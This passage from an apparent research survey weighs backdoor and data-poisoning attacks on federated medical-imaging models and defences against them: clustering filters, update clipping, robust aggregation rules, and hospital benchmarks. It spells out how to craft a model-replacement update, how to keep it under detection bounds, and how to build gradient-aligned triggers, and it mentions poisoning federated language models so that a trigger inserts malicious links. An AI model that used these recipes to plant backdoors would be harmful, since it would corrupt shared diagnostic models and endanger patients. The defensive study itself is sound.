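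Clean data can trigger alarms even without an obvious minority. In two of Tamang's five CIFAR-10 runs without poison, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, and in the other three it flagged none. Tamang has no explanation for this. If the flagged images in each run all came from one 5,000-image class, they would make up 34.6% and 30.0% of it, so the class may have split naturally, with the smaller cluster falling under the 35% limit. Chen and colleagues' 70-to-30 splits make this plausible. A limit low enough to prevent both alarms would also miss the attack at 5% poisoning, where the poison made up 33.3% of its class.

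Pooling data from several sources may make false alarms more common. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter on captioned photographs that contained no poison. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the data when they came from one source and 20% when they came from a mixture. Two earlier methods still found poison when a class combined different subgroups. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs. But these subgroups were large, and telling them apart did not help the networks classify the images. A pneumonia model can improve its predictions by learning which hospital an image came from if disease rates differ between hospitals.

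Retraining without a suspicious cluster can still make a clean cluster look poisoned. If the cluster contains nearly all the healthy children, the new model will have trained on hardly any and may classify those in the cluster as sick.

The overall false alarm rate can hide this. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 honest "no finding" images, 200 of them from children, and a filter removes 150 images, including 60 of the children's. It has removed only 1.5% of the honest images but 30% of the children's. *Picket* (2020), which describes a filter for tables of data, measures the share of each group's clean records that survive:

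$$\gamma_G = \frac{N_G^{\text{kept}}}{N_G^{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\gamma_G$ is 70% for children and 99.1% for everyone else. To estimate $\gamma_G$, the team needs records it knows are clean, so experts should verify a random sample from each group before the team runs the filter. If the filter flags none of 60 verified children's images, its false alarm rate for children is probably below 5%.

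Verified examples can also improve the filter itself if they cover the data well. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that learns from such examples. It wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the verified clean images were balanced across classes, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were not. Balancing the sample by patient group also seems sensible, although the experiment balanced only classes.

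Another approach is to compare patients only with similar patients. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) calculates a kind of spectral score separately for each combination of label and group, so a healthy child's X-ray is compared only with those of other healthy children. This works less well as groups get smaller. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out that small groups are hard to estimate and can be discovered easily by chance.

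Whatever the screening method, a person should review flagged records before deleting them. The original spectral method removes a fixed number of records from every class, even classes with no poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, with an allowance of 250 poisoned images per class, it would discard 3,750 images to remove 250 poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues suggest showing a reviewer a mosaic or an average of all the images in a cluster. The average would clearly show a patch in a fixed position or a set of small chests, but a faint trigger might not be visible in either the average or the mosaic.

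### When the data stay at the sites

In federated learning, nobody can calculate the activations of the whole dataset in one place. Each site can screen its own records, but the poisoned share of those records may be very different from the share across the federation. Suppose 20 hospitals each have 250 "no finding" images, and one of them adds 250 patched pneumonia images under the same label. In a pooled dataset, 4.8% of images with that label would be poisoned. At the dishonest hospital, the share would be 50%, the level at which both of Tamang's detectors failed. If that hospital had 5,000 honest images with the label, its poisoned share would be 4.8% and the attack would be easier to find.

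The sites could also search for a common direction. Each would send the coordinator the sum of its activations for a class and the sums of their products, from which the coordinator can calculate $\bar a$ and $v$. The sites would then score their own records. These sums work with secure aggregation. Rare patients would also be compared with more people like them. Hayase and colleagues leave a private, decentralised version of SPECTRE to future work.

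The main difficulty is that a malicious site screens its own data. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each site runs both methods and trains a small image generator on the records they flag. The coordinator averages the generators and, once the shared model has been trained, uses the generated images to teach it not to give confident answers to such inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 and road signs, with up to 40% of sites malicious, this cut the attack success rate to as low as 3.88%. But the design assumes that malicious sites run the screening program faithfully after poisoning their data.

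The screening could also disadvantage rare patient groups. The sites treat the smaller cluster in every class as suspicious, whatever its size, so honest sites also flag clean images. If those images come mostly from an unusual patient group, the shared model may learn to make less confident predictions for that group. Wehbi and colleagues also train the model on clean reference images to protect its accuracy, but this would help the group only if those images include patients from it.

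A consortium can make local screening harder to fake by running it in an enclave at each site or having an outside reviewer watch. Hashes are still useful because they let a site commit to its manifest before training and show later that it has not swapped the records. If the coordinator can inspect only updates, it has to screen sites instead of records. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* adapts SPECTRE to do this.

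## What one compromised hospital can do in federated training

If a coordinator can inspect only updates, the damage one compromised hospital can do depends on what the attacker controls there. A technician who relabels X-rays controls some of the data, but the hospital's training program still runs as agreed and sends the update it computes from the false labels. An administrator who can alter the program can send any list of numbers of the right length, even one that training on patient data could not produce.

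### Replacing the shared model in one round

Suppose five hospitals with equal numbers of records train a model together, and four honest ones each send an update of +0.10 for some parameter. If the fifth also sends +0.10, the parameter moves by 0.10. An attacker at the fifth hospital who wants it to move by 1.0 needs the five updates to add up to 5.0. The other four add up to 0.40, so the attacker sends 4.60. By doing this for every parameter, the attacker can replace the shared model with one of their choosing in a single round.

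Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this model replacement. The attacker first trains a model $X$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains a backdoor. Under FedAvg, a site $k$ that holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records then sends

$$\Delta_k = \frac{n}{n_k}(X - w_t) - \sum_{j\neq k}\frac{n_j}{n_k}\Delta_j .$$

The last term cancels the other sites' updates, which the attacker normally cannot see. But those updates tend to cancel each other late in training, so the attacker can leave the term out. In the example, the fifth hospital would then send 5.00 and the parameter would move by 1.08, which is close enough to the intended 1.00. The multiplier $n/n_k$ is 5 for one of five equal hospitals and 100 for a hospital with 1% of the records.

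Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated participants, ten of them chosen at random in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. One malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. The rate then declined gradually. An attacker who only poisoned training data could not plant the backdoor in one round. Over many rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants and their software did as well as one who poisoned the data of 20%.

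The gap was even wider for a model that predicts the next word a person will type. Eight compromised participants out of 80,000 were enough to make the backdoor work half the time. The paper gives two different figures for how many participants the attack needed with poisoned data alone, 400 and 2.5% (about 2,000).

These comparisons probably understate what poisoned data can do in a hospital consortium. In the image experiment, the coordinator multiplied each update by 1/100 before adding it, so an update of ordinary size had little effect. With five equal hospitals, the multiplier would be 1/5.

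### What a cap on updates prevents

An update of 4.60 is easy to spot among updates of 0.10. The coordinator can also shrink every update that exceeds a set size, which researchers call clipping. With a cap of 0.15, the honest updates pass unchanged, the malicious one shrinks to 0.15, and the average is

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.15}{5} = 0.11.$$

The attacker has moved the parameter only 0.01 further than an honest hospital would have. In practice, clipping limits the length of the whole update rather than the change to each parameter, so an attacker can concentrate the permitted change in the parameters that matter most for the backdoor.

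Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe two ways to keep a malicious update within bounds. The simpler one is to train the backdoored model as usual and enlarge the change only as far as the cap $S$ allows, by a factor of $S/\lVert X-w_t\rVert$. The other is to minimise

$$\alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{ano}}$$

during training, where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss on clean and backdoored examples and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the update would look to the coordinator's detector. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the update look more ordinary, at some cost to the backdoor. An attacker who can send updates in every round can accept that cost.

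### Experiments on medical images

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated a federation of five sites over 50 rounds. The sites trained on small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, using CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. They froze the part of CLIP that reads images and trained only the classifier on top. Under FedAvg, the backdoor's attack success rate was 99.93% on tissue slides (PathMNIST) and 100% on kidney cells (TissueMNIST).

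Those figures are much weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than they appear to be. The table compares FedAvg with FedProx, which penalizes large departures from the shared model, and FedPer, in which each site keeps its own classifier. The ranges cover three attack strengths.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, FedAvg | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
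| PathMNIST, FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 51–56% |
| TissueMNIST, FedAvg | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| TissueMNIST, FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | At least 99.8% |
| TissueMNIST, FedPer | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| OrganAMNIST (CT scans), FedAvg | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| OrganAMNIST (CT scans), FedPer | 40.8% | 32.7–40.6% | 0% |

Accuracy under FedAvg collapsed on all three datasets, so any ordinary test would have exposed the attack. On TissueMNIST, FedAvg and FedPer both ended at 32.07% accuracy and 100% attack success at every attack strength. These results would be expected if the models gave every image the same label, in which case the trigger did nothing. The FedProx result on the same dataset is more worrying, because accuracy barely changed while the trigger worked almost every time.

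FedPer's 0% is also a weak reason to recommend it. The image reader was frozen and each site kept its own classifier, so the sites shared nothing they had trained and a backdoor could not spread between them. The sites also gained little from the federation on that dataset, where FedPer's accuracy before the attack was less than half of FedAvg's.

Fime and colleagues don't report how many of the five sites were malicious in this test or what share of the images those sites poisoned. Their general threat model assumes one compromised site, but they describe the backdoor test as a stronger threat. The results therefore don't show what a single dishonest hospital could achieve.

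Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026), in *Let's focus*, do study a single malicious site. Researchers at Pavia, Delft and two other universities attacked federated transfer learning, in which the coordinator trains the image-reading layers on public data and freezes them before the sites train the classifier together. Freezing ought to help, since a site can no longer teach those layers to recognise a new mark. The attacker gets around this by building the trigger from features that the frozen layers already recognise:

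1. The attacker finds the parts of an image that most influence the model's answer.
2. The attacker puts a pattern there and adjusts it until training on the marked image, labelled as the target class, would change the model in the same direction as training on real images of that class. In other words, the attacker minimises
$$1-\cos\left(\nabla W^B,\nabla W^T\right),$$
where $\nabla W^B$ is the gradient for marked images and $\nabla W^T$ the gradient for real ones.
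3. The malicious site trains on the marked images with the false label and sends its update as usual. An optional extra term keeps the mark from changing the image too visibly.

Across nine datasets, three of them medical, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average and up to 96.7%. The attacker needs only access to the model and the site's data, and doesn't have to alter any software. Defences worked on some datasets, but none worked in every setting. A trigger made of the target class's own features may also fool a model that never trained on the trigger, so part of the success could be evasion rather than poisoning.

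Other attackers just want the model to fail. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) describes an attack that distorts only the regions of an image that the model relies on for its diagnosis, and adjusts the strength of the distortion to avoid notice. It was tested on chest X-rays, lymph-node slides and skin images. The attack reportedly lowered test accuracy by 44.49% using 24% of the distortion budget. This is good evidence that slightly altered images at a site can damage a federated medical model, but a loss that large would show up on any trusted test set.

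### The case that the danger is exaggerated

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) argued that attacks look strong mainly because experiments give the attacker too many advantages. Its experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each training round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Unlike in earlier work, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, which would help to undo the damage.

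The attack weakened once the attacker controlled less than 1% of participants. With 3.3% compromised, or one attacker in every round, clipping each update to a maximum size of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were below 2, so this cap left most of them unchanged. A cap of 5 stopped the backdoor only when combined with a little random noise.

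Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that some papers assume an attacker controls 25% of participants, which for Google's phone keyboard would mean about 250 million devices. With 1% of participants compromised, simple defences kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most of their tests. For federations of up to about 100 institutions, they found data poisoning "completely ineffective" even with plain averaging of the members' updates. They considered model poisoning unlikely in these federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

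That reassurance is limited. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, not backdoors. Their finding on data poisoning also fits poorly with the medical experiment on minimally distorted images, though the attacks and data were different. The argument about contracts is a judgement, not an experimental result. A contract may deter a hospital's management, but most of the attackers in Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios are employees or suppliers acting without management's knowledge.

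The percentage of participants that are compromised matters even more. One compromised hospital is 1% of a consortium of 100 equal members, 5% of a consortium of 20, and 20% of a consortium of five, far above the 3.3% that Sun and colleagues used as their heavy attack. Unlike a compromised phone, the hospital would also usually take part in every round. The sceptics' results are a good reason not to worry about a few compromised phones among millions, but they are much less reassuring for a small consortium.

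### A benchmark with fewer favours to the attacker

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran many of the published attacks under the same conditions and found errors that had made some attacks look more effective than they were. Most attack programs added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image, which a real attacker could not do. Correcting a coding mistake in an attack called A3FL made it considerably weaker.

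In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker controlled ten of 100 participants and the coordinator picked ten at random each round, so on average one of those picked was malicious. A consortium of ten hospitals with one compromised member would have about the same exposure. The attack began after the shared model had stopped improving and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds with only honest participants. The table shows the attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds and the number of rounds after the attack in which the rate stayed above 50%.

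| Trigger | Success, plain averaging | Rounds it lasted | Success, clipping | Rounds it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 | 48.9% | 127 |
| Patch divided among the attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Naturally unusual images | 46.6% | 0 | 46.8% | 0 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 90.0% | 299 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 100% | 299 |

Clipping, which caps the size of each update, did little against most of these repeated attacks because each malicious update was small. It worked far better against model replacement in a single round, cutting the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0%. A consortium that uses clipping should therefore expect an attacker to spread the poisoning over many rounds.

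Some of the optimised patterns' success comes from evasion. Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. The divided patch did poorly partly because random selection seldom put all the attackers in the same round, and it did better when they took part together. If several hospitals were compromised and every hospital trained in every round, the attackers would always take part together.

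Clipping also protects some kinds of model better than others. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% in an image model trained on CIFAR-10, but left it at 60% to 70% in a model trained on Reddit comments.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. The attack defeated 13 existing defences with at most four malicious sites out of 20, and sometimes with only one. A real hospital would rarely see the other sites' updates, so the result is better evidence that these defences can't guarantee protection than that such an attack is likely.

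Rules that limit or reject outliers catch updates far from the honest ones. Further training on clean data removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly. An attacker who faces just one of these defences can aim for the size of change that it handles badly. Some combinations of the two withstood every attack tested, but the coordinator needed a small clean dataset of its own, which in the main tests held 2,000 examples, fewer than the average site had.

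### How long a backdoor survives honest training

Honest sites start each round from the shared model and train it on clean data, which can slowly undo a malicious change. Let $b$ be the distance by which an attacker has pushed a parameter from where honest training would leave it. Suppose each honest site's update removes a fraction $r$ of that distance, while the attacker sends the largest push the cap allows, $c$, in every round. With $N$ equal sites, one of them malicious, the two forces balance when

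$$(N-1)\,r\,b = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{c}{(N-1)\,r}.$$

With a cap of 0.15 and $r = 0.1$, the attacker can hold the parameter 0.375 away from its honest value if there are five hospitals, but only about 0.08 away if there are 20. If all five hospitals then train honestly, the distance halves in about seven rounds.

The outcome is very different if clean data barely affect the parameter. If $r = 0.001$ and five hospitals train for 73 rounds, as many as FeTS ran, the compromised hospital would push the parameter about 2.1 away, and halving that distance would take nearly 700 honest rounds. These numbers are only illustrative because real parameters interact. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the same effect in their word-prediction model. Participants update the parameters for a word only if it appears in their own text, so backdoors built on rare sentences lasted longer than those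 built on common ones. A patch that no honest hospital's images contain gives an attacker a similar advantage.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, call this gradual loss "absorption" and ask whether a project can rely on it. In their setup, 100 trainers take turns updating one model, one step at a time, instead of averaging their updates. For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, they estimated that two malicious steps were enough to plant it and that its success rate stayed above 50% for 27 honest steps.

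They model the contest as a chain of states. If a malicious trainer gets each turn with probability $p$ and an honest one with probability $q = 1-p$, a backdoor that lasts $\pi$ honest steps survives on average for

$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps, since every new malicious step restores it to full strength. The long-run share of time in which it works is $\mu_A/(\mu_A+\mu_I)$, where $\mu_I$ is the average wait before the attacker plants it again. At best for the attacker, honest steps leave a half-planted backdoor intact and $\mu_I$ is $1/p$. At worst, a single honest step wipes out the progress and $\mu_I$ is $1/p^2$ for a backdoor that takes two steps. Their estimates of two and 27 steps then give these results:

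| Malicious share of turns | Time the backdoor works, worst case for attacker | Best case for attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 99% | 99.8% |

The formulas don't apply directly to hospitals that average their updates in every round, but they show why the two sides of the dispute reach such different conclusions. Honest training usually overcomes the backdoor at 1%, but at 20% the backdoor rarely has time to fade.

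When half of the trainers were malicious, absorption alone left attack success at 99.52%. Seddik and colleagues then added a check on a random 10% of training steps. It caught 90% of the malicious steps it examined, and trainers who were caught became less likely to be chosen again. Attack success fell to 7.20%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The check redoes part of the training step, which a federated coordinator can't do because it has no records to train on. A hospital consortium would need an outside reviewer or protected hardware at each site.

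Absorption also takes time. Seddik and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, because otherwise a few poisoned steps just before release would be enough. Hospitals often agree on the number of rounds in advance and all take part in the last one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic, partly because the attacker must alter the model late in training, but a compromised consortium member may be able to time this easily. The coordinator could keep secret which round is last, or finish with some rounds that include only sites whose software an outsider has checked.

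In *BackFed*, when the coordinator added only a tenth of the average update to the shared model, a backdoor took longer to plant but also lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend adding 40% to 60% as a compromise, though their test involved 100 participants and a fixed patch.

For a consortium of five to 20 hospitals, the evidence favours treating one compromised site as a serious threat. Capping the size of updates takes little computation and stops the simplest form of model replacement, so there is little reason to omit it. Because a cap doesn't stop an attacker who sends small updates over many rounds, a consortium also has to consider aggregation rules that compare the sites' updates with one another.

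### Poison spread over honest hospitals

Comparing sites helps little if the same poison has reached all of them. Fake patients could book appointments at several hospitals, or a supplier could deliver the same contaminated training examples to every member. Each hospital would then train honestly on poisoned data, and no update would stand out.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, tested data poisoning on language models that 25 sites tuned together to answer general questions. Attackers poisoned 10% of the examples at every site so that a trigger made the model add a malicious link to its answer. Without a defence, the attack success rate was above 90% in 13 of 16 tests. Defences that compare the sites' updates, such as taking their median, mostly left the rate about as high.

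Their defence looks for the poisoned examples before training starts:

1. Each site calculates the gradient that every example produces in one small part of the model and converts it into frequencies, much as software can break a sound into tones. Examples that all teach the same trigger tend to look alike in this form.
2. The site divides its examples into clusters and sends the coordinator only the centre of the largest one.
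3. The coordinator clusters those centres in turn and sends the average of the largest group back to every site.
4. Each site clusters its examples again with this common centre included, and trains only on the cluster that contains it.

The exchange in the middle matters because a site may have too few examples to recognise the poison by itself, or may hold more poisoned examples than clean ones. In the main tests, the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero. It sometimes discarded clean data too, and in the test with the lowest detection rate, about a quarter of the removed examples were clean. When the data contained no poison, filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

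The method fails if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones at every site. It worked when 60% of sites held mostly poisoned data from two unrelated attackers, because the clean sites still formed the largest group. Zhao and colleagues assume that every site runs the filter honestly, and suggest combining the filter with a separate defence against malicious sites. They did not test it on medical records, where it might also discard honest records from rare patient groups.

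## Choosing an aggregation rule for a few hospitals

A coordinator that can see each site's update can use a rule that gives less influence to an update unlike the others, instead of averaging them all. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that under any weighted average with fixed weights, one bad site can force any result, as in model replacement. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives but have mostly tested them on 20 to 100 simulated sites of equal size. Hospital consortia are smaller and much more uneven, and several of the rules work badly there or not at all.

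### Seven rules and the number of sites they need

Suppose $N$ sites send updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N$, and up to $f$ of the sites are bad. The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter $j$ separately and takes the middle of the values the sites sent:

$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{N,j}).$$

The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $\Delta_{(i),j}$ as the $i$-th smallest value,

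$$g_j = \frac{1}{N-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{N-f}\Delta_{(i),j}.$$

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each site a score, the sum of squared distances to the $N-f-2$ updates closest to its own (the set $C_i$), and uses only the update with the lowest score:

$$s_i = \sum_{l\in C_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_l\rVert^2.$$

Blanchard and colleagues limited the score to near neighbours because two colluders could defeat a score based on all the updates. One would send a huge update that pulls the average far from the honest updates, and the other would send that average, which has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

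Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores (the set $M$), usually with $m = N-f$:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\Delta_i.$$

Distances add up small differences over all the parameters, so an attacker can hide a large change to one parameter among honest differences in millions of others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, designed Bulyan to leave less room for this. It applies Krum repeatedly to choose $N-2f$ updates. For each parameter it then drops $2f$ extreme values and averages the remaining ones (the set $B_j$):

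$$g_j = \frac{1}{N-4f}\sum_{i\in B_j}\Delta_{i,j}.$$

The exact counts vary between publications. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a version that keeps two fewer updates at each stage.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$g = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\lVert z-\Delta_i\rVert.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are $1/N$ if every site counts equally, or each site's share of the records.

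Centred clipping starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far any site can pull away from it. It repeats the step

$$v \leftarrow v+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\Delta_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the longest pull it allows.

Suppose five hospitals send 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 4.60 for one parameter. The average is 1.00. The median is 0.10, and it would still be 0.10 if the fifth hospital had sent 460.

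| Rule | Sites needed for $f$ bad ones | Sites needed for one | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No number is enough | – | 1.00 |
| Median | $2f+1$ | 3 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | $2f+1$ | 3 | 0.107 |
| Geometric median | $2f+1$ | 3 | 0.10 |
| Centred clipping (one step from 0.10, $\tau=0.15$) | $2f+1$ | 3 | 0.13 |
| Krum | $2f+3$ | 5 | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum | $2f+3$ | 5 | 0.10 |
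| Bulyan | $4f+3$ | 7 | Too few sites |

A project with four hospitals therefore can't use Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan. Its trimmed mean equals the median, because dropping the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median.

The limit for Krum comes from its original proof. With four hospitals and one attacker, each score depends on a single neighbour, so the attacker can make any honest update win by sending a near copy of it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that if each score counts one more neighbour, Krum and Multi-Krum have some guarantee whenever $N > 2f$, which includes four hospitals with one attacker. The guarantee is loose for so few sites, and most software probably uses the original definition, so a four-hospital project has little reason to prefer this version to the median.

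### Why differing patients lower the limit

Suppose three hospitals send values near 0.10 and a fourth sends 0.90. The fourth may be an attacker or the consortium's only children's hospital, and the coordinator cannot tell which from the four numbers alone. An aggregation rule that ignores the 0.90 would serve children poorly if the hospital is honest, but one that follows it would help an attacker.

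Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this ambiguity into a limit that applies to every rule. They describe how much the honest sites differ with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2.$$

$H$ is the set of honest sites, $\nabla L_i(w)$ is the gradient on site $i$'s own data, and $\nabla L_H(w)$ is the average of those gradients. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains once the model suits the honest sites as well as it can on average. $B$ limits how much the disagreement can grow when the model is far from that point. No rule can guarantee a useful model unless

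$$\frac{f}{N}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

If $B$ is zero, a rule can in principle tolerate bad sites as long as they make up less than half of the total. The more the honest sites differ, the fewer bad ones it can tolerate. Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable. Bareilles and colleagues measure this error as the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates, and show that in the worst case it is at least $f/(N-2f)$ for any rule.

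| Sites | Bad sites | $B^2$ must be below | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% of honest variance |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 33% |

These are worst cases, and a consortium can't easily measure its own $B$. But Allouah and colleagues saw a similar limit in an experiment where ten honest participants each held images of only one handwritten digit. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were bad. Hospitals rarely differ that much, though a consortium of specialist clinics might come close.

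Collecting more records at each hospital doesn't remove the differences between hospitals' patients. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that if all sites draw from the same population, the error that bad sites cause under the trimmed mean shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records per site. But a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital draw from different populations, and their updates will still differ however precise more records make them.

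Mixing the updates before applying a rule helps somewhat. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces each update with the average of the $N-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. In the five-hospital example, the four honest values all become 0.10 and the malicious one becomes 1.23. Mixing brings the worst-case error of the median, the geometric median and Krum down to the same order as the lowest any rule can achieve. But it treats an unusual honest hospital exactly like the attacker, so it improves the average result without protecting that hospital's patients.

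### A test on real hospital data

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) provides the best evidence on small consortia. The study used three datasets from FLamby, a benchmark of medical data split by source institution.

| Dataset | Sites | Largest share of training data | Smallest share | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) | Logistic regression | Accuracy |
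| Breast cancer survival (TCGA) | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) | Linear survival model | C-index |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% (9,930 images) | Centre 5, 1.9% (351 images) | Linear layer on a frozen image network | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on each type of lesion, so common types don't dominate it.

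Malkani carried out 54,214 training runs, usually with 20 random seeds per setting. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, shifted their updates slightly against the honest average, or hid a harmful update within the normal spread of honest ones. Every rule had an unweighted version, in which all hospitals count equally, and every rule except Krum also had a version weighted by number of records. Krum has no weighted version because it picks a single update.

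A hospital that turns malicious does harm in two ways, because the consortium loses its honest data and also receives its bad updates. To separate them, Malkani trained control models without the hospital, while the other hospitals processed exactly the same batches of records as before:

$$\underbrace{\text{attacked}-\text{clean}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{\text{control}-\text{clean}}_{\text{lost data}}+\underbrace{\text{attacked}-\text{control}}_{\text{attack damage}}.$$

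This is a clear improvement on earlier tests, which would have blamed the rule for the whole drop.

### When one hospital holds more than half the data

A weighted median sorts the sites' values from lowest to highest, adds up their shares of the records, and picks the value at which the total reaches 50%. If one hospital holds more than half the records, the median is that hospital's value, whatever the others send. In the skin dataset, centre 0 held 53.4% of the records, so the weighted median copied its update in every round, and the weighted geometric median did almost the same.

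The weighted median hurt the other centres even when nobody was attacking. Centre 1's accuracy was 74.3% with weighted FedAvg and 43.1% with the weighted median. The five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on their own patients if they left the federation, so they gained almost nothing from it. When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median selected its malicious update, and overall accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

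The usual check looks at the number of sites, and every rule that six sites allow had passed it. A consortium therefore also has to check each site's share of the data, and repeat that check when its membership changes. No hospital in the heart data holds a majority of the records, but if Cleveland left, Hungary would hold 59.9% of the rest.

### Lost data and attack damage

The table shows the changes in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked, averaged over the attacks. The average excludes the attack that keeps its update within the spread of honest updates, because Malkani built it partly from the attacker's own honest update, which would have restored some of the missing data.

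| Rule | Skin: lost data | Skin: attack damage | Heart: lost data | Heart: attack damage | Breast: lost data | Breast: attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, unweighted | −10.6 | −8.5 | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 |
| FedAvg, weighted | −15.9 | −17.6 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −3.5 | −25.8 |
| Median, unweighted | −7.5 | −3.8 | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| Median, weighted | −11.4 | −25.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −7.9 |
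| Geometric median, unweighted | −7.7 | −3.3 | −15.0 | −1.4 | −6.2 | −6.9 |
| Centred clipping, unweighted | −10.4 | −2.9 | −19.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −15.6 | −16.1 | −3.1 | −11.1 | −3.5 | −14.1 |

On the skin and heart data, the unweighted rules largely blocked the attack, and most of the drop in performance came from the loss of data. A team without the controls might have concluded that the rules had failed. In the breast cancer data, no region is large enough for its absence to matter much, and the attack did more damage than the loss of data under four of the six unweighted robust rules.

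Calling the heart result "lost data" is slightly misleading. Removing Cleveland lowered performance by 1.9 points under weighted FedAvg but by 19.1 under the unweighted median, although the same records were missing. Most of the 19.1-point drop must therefore come from how the median treats the three remaining hospitals, where Switzerland's 30 patients count as much as Hungary's 172. The defence lowered performance far more than the attack itself, which did almost no damage.

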